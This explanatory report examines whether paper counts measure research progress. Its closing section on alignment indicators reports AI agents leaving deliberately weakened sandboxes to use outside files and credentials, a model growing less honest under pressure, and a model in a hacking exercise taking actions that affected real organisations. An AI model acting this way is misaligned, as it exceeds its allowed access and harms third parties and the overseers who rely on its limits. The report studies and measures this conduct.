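When growth is expressed in logarithms, growth in the number of papers is the sum of growth in the number of authors and growth in output per author. Output is counted fractionally, so each of four co-authors gets credit for a quarter of a paper. For computer science papers on arXiv, the number of authors accounts for 98.9 per cent of the growth from 2022 to 2025, the years after ChatGPT appeared, and output per author for 1.1 per cent.

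The pattern is old. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, found that from 1990 to 2012 the publications of the ACM, the main computing society, grew by 9.3 per cent a year and the number of authors by 10.6 per cent.

An average can hide a lot, however, and Li and colleagues also followed the same people over time.

| Authors of computer science papers on arXiv | Number | Average output, 2021 | Average output, 2025 |
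|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Active in 2021 but not 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
| First appeared after 2021, active in 2025 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Appeared before 2021, absent that year, active in 2025 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |

The number of active authors almost doubled, from about 156,000 to 309,000, while average output stayed near 0.5. But authors active in both years raised their output by 41 per cent. Calculated from the table, their extra output equals about a quarter of the net growth in papers. The average stayed flat because so many newcomers who write little joined them.

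The identity also does not show what caused the growth. If an AI tool helps someone finish a paper they would otherwise have abandoned, the number of authors may rise instead of output per author. Teams have also grown, from an average of 2.6 authors per paper in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025. If a laboratory starts listing two more colleagues on each paper, the number of authors can rise with no change in the work.

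Li and colleagues partly address this by repeating the calculation with first authors only, which extra names cannot inflate. The number of authors still accounted for 91.1 per cent of the growth from 2022 to 2025.

Growth in papers probably represents more distinct attempts when more people are publishing than when the same people publish more often. But about three quarters of those who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, many of them in computer science. Some of the growth therefore comes from researchers who started posting their work on arXiv, where analysts count it.

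### Papers written with AI

Submissions have risen steeply since AI tools became good at writing. Ellington and colleagues report that ICLR received 11,603 papers for its 2025 conference and 19,525 for 2026, a 68 per cent increase, while arXiv's yearly total rose 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many of these papers AI wrote, so researchers look for traces in the prose. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) measured how often NeurIPS abstracts use words that oversell a result. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after late 2022, which fits the spread of AI writing tools. But the rise began years earlier, so it is weak evidence about how much AI contributed.

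Evidence on fully automated papers is more direct. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 45 manuscripts produced by six AI research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them. Human reviewers read those ten and reported made-up or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their reviews. In an earlier experiment, AI reviewers gave a set of AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, and people gave the same papers 3.8. If conferences came to rely on AI reviewers, their counts of accepted papers could rise without any improvement in the research.

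Conferences and arXiv have responded with new rules, which Li and colleagues summarise. Since January 2026, arXiv has automatically approved new submitters only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the same area. Anyone else needs a personal endorsement. ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027 require authors to review other submissions in return for having their own reviewed. At ICLR 2027, each person may be an author of at most one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors.

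These rules can change a paper count even if the research stays the same. Two thirds of the authors active on arXiv in 2025 had first posted a computer science paper there after 2021, so a barrier to newcomers could produce a visible dip in the count. Someone unaware of the rule might mistake the dip for a loss of interest in the subject.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

AI can also produce a large number of papers with real results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. By comparison, three leading conferences accepted 657 interpretability papers from 2019 to 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors.

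Paper counts, distinct results and human effort usually rise together, but they didn't in this release. There are almost twice as many manuscripts as problems, so a paper count would nearly double the apparent number of distinct results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Human effort per manuscript was small, and economists who measure research effort by the number of authors would find almost none here.

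OpenAI also disclosed how many problems its model attempted, a figure that scientific papers almost always omit. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Ordinary paper counts consist mostly of successes, and nobody knows how many failed attempts there were. A rising count may therefore mean that researchers are succeeding more often or merely that they are trying more often.

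Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of output. A proof of an open problem does not depend on a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline, and a proof-checking program can determine whether it is correct. OpenAI warned that results without such a check may contain errors. Machine-learning papers have no equivalent check, so someone has to rerun the experiments, and AI agents have begun to do that too.

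Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce the main result of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The highest success rate was 41 per cent on papers that came with code, data and a trained model, and 15 per cent on papers without code. Most failures are weak evidence about the papers, because the agents often stopped early, using on average 29 per cent of the computing time they were allowed. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human researcher who reproduced 162 of 255 papers in a long-running effort, without using the authors' code.

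A much larger attempt followed the ICML conference in 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for participating agents, set the aim of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers over 19 days. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23 per cent. Only 266 papers, about 12 per cent, passed in full.

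Many tests were smaller than the originals or lacked the authors' materials, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A failed test is a reason to recheck a paper but does not prove it contains a mistake. Participants recorded their work in 6,816 public logbooks, about three per paper tested, which the conference's paper count does not include.

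## Hype cycles: does a surge or fall in papers mean anything?

Even a count free of duplicates rises and falls over the years, and many people see those swings as hype. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner first published in 1995. It plots expectations of a new technology over time. After a trigger, such as a striking demonstration, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and partly recover as people find practical uses. Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve every year. It tells clients that the method gives a view of how a technology will evolve, and they use it to decide how early to invest.

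If Gartner is right, a forecaster who sees interest in a subfield collapse should expect it to recover.

### Expectations, performance and papers

Technical performance usually follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. A common formula is

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where P is performance at time t, L is the limit, k sets the speed and m is the moment when performance reaches half the limit. Marketing researchers use the same shape for adoption, the share of people who use a product. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, place most of the hype curve before adoption starts, when few people have tried the technology and hopes have little to do with experience.

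If L is 100 and k is 1 per year, performance in successive years around the midpoint is about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95, so the yearly gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. If researchers published one paper for each point gained, the count would roughly triple and then drop by two thirds, even though performance improved every year. The number of papers on re-identification may have followed this pattern, since it levelled off in 2020 while scores kept rising.

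The formula also explains why a surge doesn't show how far a technology will go. While P is small compared with the limit L, P grows at a rate of about k, whatever L is. A technology that will stall at 20 and one that will reach 100 look much the same in their early years.

Even a full hype curve, including the recovery, can appear without any disappointment. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) derives hype-shaped curves from a simple mathematical model that uses the rate of research publication to measure a technology's early impact. The invented figures below show one way this could happen.

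| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 10 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Articles about products | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 60 | 105 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

The total peaks, sinks and partly recovers simply because researchers finish before journalists get going.

A topic's paper count may also rise only because the whole field is growing. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five leading conferences by topic. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of papers on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, grew 8.7-fold. The total number of accepted papers grew 8.1-fold, so the topic's share rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent.

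A topic's share of papers can fall while its count rises. The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate pictures by turning random noise into an image step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. The 2025 count was 24 per cent higher than the year before, but the total number of papers at the conferences grew by 38 per cent, so the share on diffusion models fell from 11.8 to 10.6 per cent.

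### How many technologies complete the cycle

Researchers who have checked the hype cycle have mostly found fault with it. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined Gartner's energy-sector reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. It tested three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels and power plants that turn coal into gas) against counts of news articles and web searches. The paper strongly criticised Gartner's approach and urged the company to adopt an explicit mathematical model, so that it could place technologies on the cycle by measurement.

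Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle curves, which doesn't assume the hype cycle model is correct. Shi and Herniman add that users of the model have never agreed on whether its vertical axis shows expectations or visibility, which makes the model hard to test.

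Neither study gives a simple success rate. In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. He explains in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) that he could not find anyone who had already done so. His firm says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

The Economist extended Mullany's work in a 2024 column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten do not come back. Together, these estimates imply that about 50 in 100 technologies fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. The other 50 never have a trough. Cloud computing, for example, spread steadily, while the excitement over 3D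 printers in every home faded and has not returned.

These figures are rough because they depend on Gartner's judgements about where each technology stood and on which technologies it chose to include. But by these estimates, most technologies in the trough do not recover.

Whether interest in AI appears to be rising or falling also depends on the measure. The column reports that research interest was declining as late as 2020, yet the five conferences accepted 17 per cent more papers that year than in 2019.

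### Do papers lead or follow attention?

A paper count would be a useful early warning if researchers moved before the press and investors, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Shi and Herniman cite earlier work finding that early adopters follow technical publications while late adopters follow the mainstream media. Research can also end a wave of enthusiasm when its results contradict the promises that started it.

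Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, fits this picture only in part. Researchers published 116 papers on it in 2014, years before most people had heard of it. In 2023 they published over 34,000, according to Mondaq's *WIPO issues a patent landscape report on generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)*, a summary of work by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. More than 45 per cent of the papers in the ten-year count came from that year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* credits the new generation of models with setting off research and large corporate investments.

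Khanbayov and Kurban found the same timing at the conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025.

Patents came later still. WIPO counted about 14,000 new inventions in generative AI in 2023 and more than 37,000 in 2025. Part of that delay is because patent offices generally publish an application about 18 months after it is filed.

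So a few papers appeared before the public started paying attention, and most appeared after. A forecaster in 2018 could have learned something from the early papers if they had known to watch them, but could have learned little from the 2023 surge beyond what newspapers were already reporting. It is harder to say whether investment grew before the number of papers did, because WIPO describes the growth in research and investment together, without separating them in time.

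### Why a count falls

A forecaster should check whether the database changed before attributing a surge or fall in papers to the research itself. In Web of Science, the number of AI papers rose to almost 17,000 in 2006 and then fell sharply. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015) attributes the fall mainly to Web of Science dropping the "Lecture Notes" book series from its main science index. Shrinking government budgets may have contributed.

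Papers on a topic can fall because the problem was solved, but good examples are scarce. Researchers tend to replace a solved benchmark with a harder one, as happened with GLUE, and keep publishing. Machine translation may be the best candidate. At ACL, the leading conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Translation programs were very good by then, but researchers may instead have moved on because large language models could translate without being designed for it.

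Expert systems, which reason from rules written down by human specialists, were AI's main commercial hope in the 1980s. The usual explanation for why people gave up on them is that the rules were expensive to write and harder to keep up to date. The size of the decline is hard to measure. Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, used a statistical model to track expert systems and other topics through 168,757 publications from 25 journals and conferences.

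Only ten of the 25 have papers from before 1994, and they include *Expert Systems with Applications* and *Knowledge-Based Systems*. The early data therefore probably overstate expert systems' share of AI research, which would make any later decline look steeper than it was. The study also measures a topic by its average share of the papers in each period. Because the total number of papers grew exponentially, that share could shrink even as the number of papers on expert systems rose.

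*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that journal articles emphasise expert systems more, while conference papers favour robotics and deep learning. Much of the work on expert systems stayed in journals, so someone who counted only conference papers would wrongly conclude that the subject had died. The same study puts 34 of its 150 AI topics in a group that is declining in popularity, so decline is fairly common.

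Interest in a method can fall because a better one appears. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the main way to generate realistic images in the late 2010s. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) found 463 papers on them, with more every year from 2014 to 2019. Diffusion models then produced better pictures. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) explains that diffusion models are more stable to train and don't suffer from mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps making a few kinds of picture. Their main drawback was that they were slow. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) reports that diffusion models had drawn some of the attention away from GANs, whose theory was by then mature.

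The count of 463 stops in June 2020, before the change, so it shows the rise of GANs but not how far GAN papers later fell. Patents lagged well behind the research. In 2025 WIPO still counted 5,200 new GAN inventions, more than for diffusion models and second only to the 14,100 for large language models. A forecaster who took a fall in GAN papers as a bad sign for image generation would have been wrong, because the field was moving to a better method.

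Even when a method clearly declines, the count may not show what replaced it. At the computer vision conference CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building a 3D scene from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023. Khanbayov and Kurban link the decline to diffusion models in one passage and to Gaussian splatting, another 3D method, in a second.

A keyword can become less common because researchers have renamed the topic. The phrase "pre-trained language models" peaked at ACL in 2021, and then authors began to call the same things "large language models". Neural networks went through a similar change over a longer period. *Measuring scientific buzz* (Vasan and West, 2018) looked for bursts, periods when a keyword suddenly becomes much more common. "Neural networks" had by far the biggest burst in AI, from 1991 to 2000, and no keyword had a strong one between 2005 and 2012. Much of the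 later work appeared under the name "deep learning". Counted under both names, neural networks come close to a full hype cycle, but under the original keyword alone they look like a fad that ended.

Only 8.85 per cent of the AI keywords in Vasan and West's data appeared in more than four papers.

Work on adversarial robustness is appearing under new names as researchers turn from image classifiers to attacks on language models. In the 2026 conference count, much of this newer work falls under red-teaming or safeguards, which together have more papers than adversarial robustness. Carlini's list and its continuation, which include both kinds of work, are still growing, but a forecaster who counts only defences for image classifiers might think the subject is fading.

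Adding the categories together would measure effort more fairly, but it would not extend the record of progress, because the old score for images does not apply to jailbreaks.

### What the shape of a curve can forecast

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether early growth predicts later growth. They flagged a topic if it was new, had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, had appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. In 2022 this rule flagged 71 of 223 topics. Of those, 19 (27 per cent) at least tripled their yearly paper count by 2025, compared with 11 of the 152 topics it didn't flag (7 per cent).

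The early growth was informative, but the test is a little generous. Although the researchers set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, they chose the criteria after studying five famous surges, including Gaussian splatting, which emerged only in 2024. Tripling is also an easy threshold to meet, since total accepted papers grew 2.3-fold over the same three years.

The rule missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the topic wasn't new enough. Mechanistic interpretability did meet the criteria in 2025, after growing from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 and then 100. Khanbayov and Kurban think it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. That may well be right, but their study has no data on whether the papers on any topic solved anything.

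A forecaster can learn even less from a fall in the count without looking at other evidence. The table lists signs that would help separate the causes.

| Why the count fell | Record scores | Papers on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| The database changed | Carry on as before | Many topics fall in the same year |
| The problem was solved | Near the ceiling, and the methods work in use | Researchers move to different problems |
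| People gave up | Stuck well below the ceiling | Researchers move to different problems |
| A better approach replaced it | The new approach holds the records | Papers on the new approach rise |
| The name changed | Similar methods keep improving | The same authors publish under the new name |

The number of papers on a problem can fall because the problem was solved or because researchers abandoned it, and only benchmark scores distinguish the two. In a subfield without an agreed benchmark, such as interpretability, a fall could mean either.

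## Which indicators would better forecast when alignment problems get solved

Alignment means getting an AI model to pursue what its developers intend, and an alignment problem is a specific way a model fails to do this. For example, a model may use passwords without permission or lie because its instructions require it. Developers can reduce one problem while another gets worse. During 2026, successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos misused outside passwords and files less and less often, yet Anthropic reported in September that one of them, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Forecasters therefore have to name the problem and define what would count as solving it.

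### What "solved" could mean

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Developers usually run them in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that sets limits on which files an agent can open, which programs it can use and whether it can go online. Sandboxes sometimes have holes, so one alignment problem is getting agents to respect the limits even when they find a hole and something outside would help them finish the task.

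A developer might call this problem solved once misbehaviour on a fixed test falls below some level. A stricter judge would require outsiders to get the same result on their own tests, with a model that did not detect it was being tested. The strictest standard, and the only one that amounts to technical progress in the full sense, is that agents stay within their limits in ordinary use, and that later models still do so when they are more capable than the people checking them.

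Each standard also needs a number. If n independent trials produce no misbehaviour, the true rate r may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

A clean run of 1,700 trials is compatible with an incident rate of 0.18 per cent. At that rate, a company whose agents met 1,000 such temptations a day would have nearly two incidents daily. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

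### What the indicator has to do

A leading indicator for alignment has to change before the outcome does, and it has to resist gaming, which can happen without bad faith. If a developer trains away every fault that a test reveals, the model will pass that test even if it has other faults that the test misses.

The indicator should also have a known ceiling, because nobody can tell how far away a solution is without knowing what score it would get. The estimate that people would score about 90 per cent on the CIFAR-10 robustness test came only in 2024, and until then readers could easily have assumed the target was 100.

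Seven indicators might meet these requirements better than a paper count. The table lists what a forecaster would have seen from each one in the three subfields.

| Candidate | Adversarial robustness | Deepfake detection | Interpretability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of claims under re-evaluation | By 2018, most defences failed but adversarial training held up | By 2025, most published detectors failed outside tests | Some saliency maps failed in 2018, and autoencoders lost to prompting in 2025 | Direct tests |
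| Fresh or in-the-wild tests | Stronger attacks lowered most scores | Near guessing on real fakes | Little recent gain on unfamiliar circuit tasks | Direct tests |
| Distance to a known ceiling | About halfway from the 2019 record by 2024 | Almost there on old tests, which was misleading | No known ceiling | One estimate, for robustness |
| Cost per further gain | Human level out of reach by scaling alone | No figures | No agreed score to put a price on | One extrapolation |
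| Uptake in release decisions | No clear case | Companies sell detectors, but people spotted most election fakes | One well-documented audit | Single cases and inference |
| Position in citation networks | No test | No test | No test | Inference |
| Expert forecasts and markets | Too optimistic about 2022 | No scored forecast | Main forecast not due before 2030 | One scored forecast |

### Re-evaluation, fresh tests and cost

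Re-evaluation has the best record of the seven indicators, though the evidence is a single case judged in hindsight. Someone who read the 2018 re-test of defences could have picked out adversarial training, the method behind every CIFAR-10 record from 2019 to 2024. A paper count weighted all nine defences equally.

Researchers can also track over time what share of claims survive testing. For recommender systems, the share of papers whose methods auditors could run was almost the same in 2025 as in 2019. This indicator is slow, because somebody has to publish a claim before anyone can test it. Researchers could also raise the survival rate by making more modest claims, though that would make the literature more honest.

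Fresh tests raise a different difficulty. This year's test may be harder than last year's, so a lower score does not always mean worse methods. Running last year's method on both tests separates the two effects:

loss to new conditions = old method on old test − old method on new test

gain from research = new method on new test − old method on new test

Suppose an old deepfake detector has an AUC of 0.80 on last year's fakes and 0.72 on this year's, and a new detector gets 0.78 on this year's. New generators lowered the AUC by 0.08, and research raised it by 0.06. An analyst who had both numbers every year could test whether growth in papers comes before larger gains from research. Nobody has published such a series for deepfakes. The claim that it would forecast better than a paper count is an inference from how badly the old benchmarks did.

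The effort needed to break an AI system's safeguards is a useful measure when every system can still be broken. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, describes how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this change, since the experts eventually broke every system they tested.

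Hours of expert work are also hard for a developer to game, provided the experts are free to try anything. But if AI tools come to do most of the work of finding jailbreaks, experts will be able to make many more attempts per hour, and the measured time could fall even though the safeguards had not changed. The measure also has no upper limit, so someone must decide how many hours would be enough.

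### Uptake in release decisions

A company's decision to rely on a method is evidence that the method is useful. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are safe to run, partly because its alignment test results make severe hidden misalignment unlikely. The company also runs its sandbox test before each release. Alignment measures have therefore reached the stage that interpretability reached with the audit of Sonnet 4.5.

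Uptake by companies usually moves late, because a company adopts a method after it works, and it is hard to judge from outside. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest Claude release, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees for now with Anthropic's view that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he objects that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides largely by overall impression. On biological risk, he asks which higher number would have crossed the threshold. A test that could never stop a release is weak evidence of uptake, so the indicator should count tests with a limit that the company stated in advance.

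### Position in citation networks

Christopher Magee's group at MIT tries to estimate how fast a technology is improving without measuring its performance at all. The group uses the technology improvement rate, a generalisation of Moore's Law. If performance grows exponentially,

P(t) = P₀ × e^(kt)

where P₀ is the starting performance, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. A k of 0.35 means that performance doubles about every two years.

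To estimate k, analysts treat patents as a network in which each citation links a newer invention to an older one. They calculate how central a technology's patents are, meaning how much of the flow of ideas through the network passes through them. They assume that technologies in the middle of this flow can draw on advances from many other fields and so improve faster.

In *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) applied the method to branches of applied and industrial AI. They say there is no precise way to compare the performance of different AI methods. Based on their results, they stress the future importance of rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and knowledge representation.

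The approach is attractive because it works for a field with no benchmark. But the estimated improvement rates rely on a link between centrality and performance taken from earlier work on other technologies. For AI, comparing the estimated rates with later benchmark gains would be a convincing check.

Patents lag well behind research, as they did with generative adversarial networks. Much alignment research appears as papers, blog posts or unpublished changes to training, and developers have little reason to patent a way to make a model more honest. These are inferences, but they suggest that a patent network would show progress on alignment late or not at all.

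### Expert forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasters can combine all the other indicators with knowledge that isn't in any database. Their record on adversarial robustness is poor, though it consists of only one contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. He reported a year later in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that they had expected a robust accuracy of about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 by the middle of 2022. The best result was still 66.6 per cent, so a prediction of no change would have been right.

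The same forecasters expected AI to score about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored 50. They overestimated progress on a safety problem and badly underestimated progress on a capability. Two scores can't establish a pattern, but the combination is worrying for anyone who assumes that safety will keep pace with capability.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, need a rule for deciding who has won. A market on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be settled by measurement, but "alignment solved" provides no such rule, so traders would be betting partly on how a judge will interpret the phrase.

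### Safety scores that follow capability

An obvious alternative is to plot scores on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such scores measure anything separate from a model's general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a range of capability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to the same mean and spread and then found the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. A model's position along it is its capability score:

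capability score of model i = w₁b_i1 + w₂b_i2 + … + w_kb_ik

Each b is the model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation across the models between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
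| QuALITY | Right answers about long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

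The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top four benchmarks in the table track general ability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests track each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measure capability. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low, but warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

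The choice of formula can decide the result. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better, and which splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that answers with 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that answers with 99 per cent confidence but is right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only 0.20 when they used the square root of the first part alone.

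Defenders of alignment research argue that capability is what a model can do, while alignment is whether people can aim it at a chosen goal. Ren and colleagues answer that standard benchmarks do not capture this difference, whatever its merits in theory. They dismiss verbal arguments in general, which failed to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. Their evidence supports their claims about benchmarks better than their doubts about the theory, since a problem can be distinct from capability even if nobody has measured it well.

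If a benchmark score correlates highly with capability, an analyst can predict it from the growth of computing power. The number of truthfulness papers would probably not improve that forecast. The score might still reach its ceiling, and the problem would then be solved if the benchmark captured all of it. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should work on problems that greater capability alone will not fix.

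They also describe three reasons work gets a safety label. Readers tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their work in terms funders like. Each can raise the count of safety papers without any change in the research.

Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and they advise repeating the measurements as training methods change. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have since become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The essay's graphs are sketches of its writer's intuitions. Even if alignment and capability have risen together, that does not settle the dispute, because greater capability could itself improve alignment, or developers could have put more work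 into alignment as their models grew stronger.

### Misbehaviour from one model to the next

Anthropic's sandbox test, Siren, is a better candidate than most of those benchmarks because its results have not simply followed capability. Testers give a model a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, put something useful for the task outside it, and watch whether the model goes out to get it (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

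According to a Chinese news report by Yang (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. Instructions may stress urgency or tell the model to search for what it needs, but they never ask it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use what is outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the whole test.

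Three measures of misbehaviour give quite different results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models used files or credentials from outside. Yang reports how often they did so without reasonable authority and how often they reached outside at all.

| Model | Reached outside, or tried to | Used what was outside | Used it without reasonable authority |
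|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | – | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21–32% | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The ranges cover the newest models together. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the rate of use fell by a factor of more than 12 in five months. The improvement from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 is too small to mean anything, because chance alone would move the difference by about 0.6 points if each model ran all 1,700 scenarios. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios, so the problem is far from solved if the standard is that a model stays inside it.

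Paper counts would not have predicted this drop. The 2026 conference count included nine papers on control over eight years, while the change happened inside one company within a few months. Yang reports that Anthropic does not fully know the cause, though its researchers think examples of good behaviour in the training data and training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Without a full explanation, the improvement is hard to extrapolate, because the next training run might undo it.

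Changes outside the model can matter as much as a new model. Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the instructions described it and its rules and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. With two other measures added, the rate of unauthorised use was zero for five models and 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5, which had the highest rate without the protection. A forecaster should therefore specify whether "solved" refers to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards.

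Results from other tests suggest caution about any single falling rate. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model of April 2026, had a destructive action rate of 0.8 per cent, down from 25 per cent two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on the model. *Overview* also describes the model as Anthropic's best aligned so far but the one that posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Mythos 5, which arrived two months later, used outside resources in 39 per cent of Siren's scenarios.

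The risk depends on both quantities:

expected harm = number of opportunities × rate of misbehaviour × harm per incident

If the rate of incidents per agent falls tenfold while companies run ten times as many agents and each incident does twice the damage, expected harm doubles. An indicator that tracks only the incident rate would still show progress.

### Incidents outside the designed tests

Real incidents are the closest thing alignment has to a test under real-world conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 35 per cent given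 so few runs), it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for such cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, all of which the company already knew about. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

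Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would give a tiny, meaningless rate, because the model had a chance to attack a real system in hardly any of them. To use incidents as an indicator, analysts would need the number of such chances, which nobody publishes.

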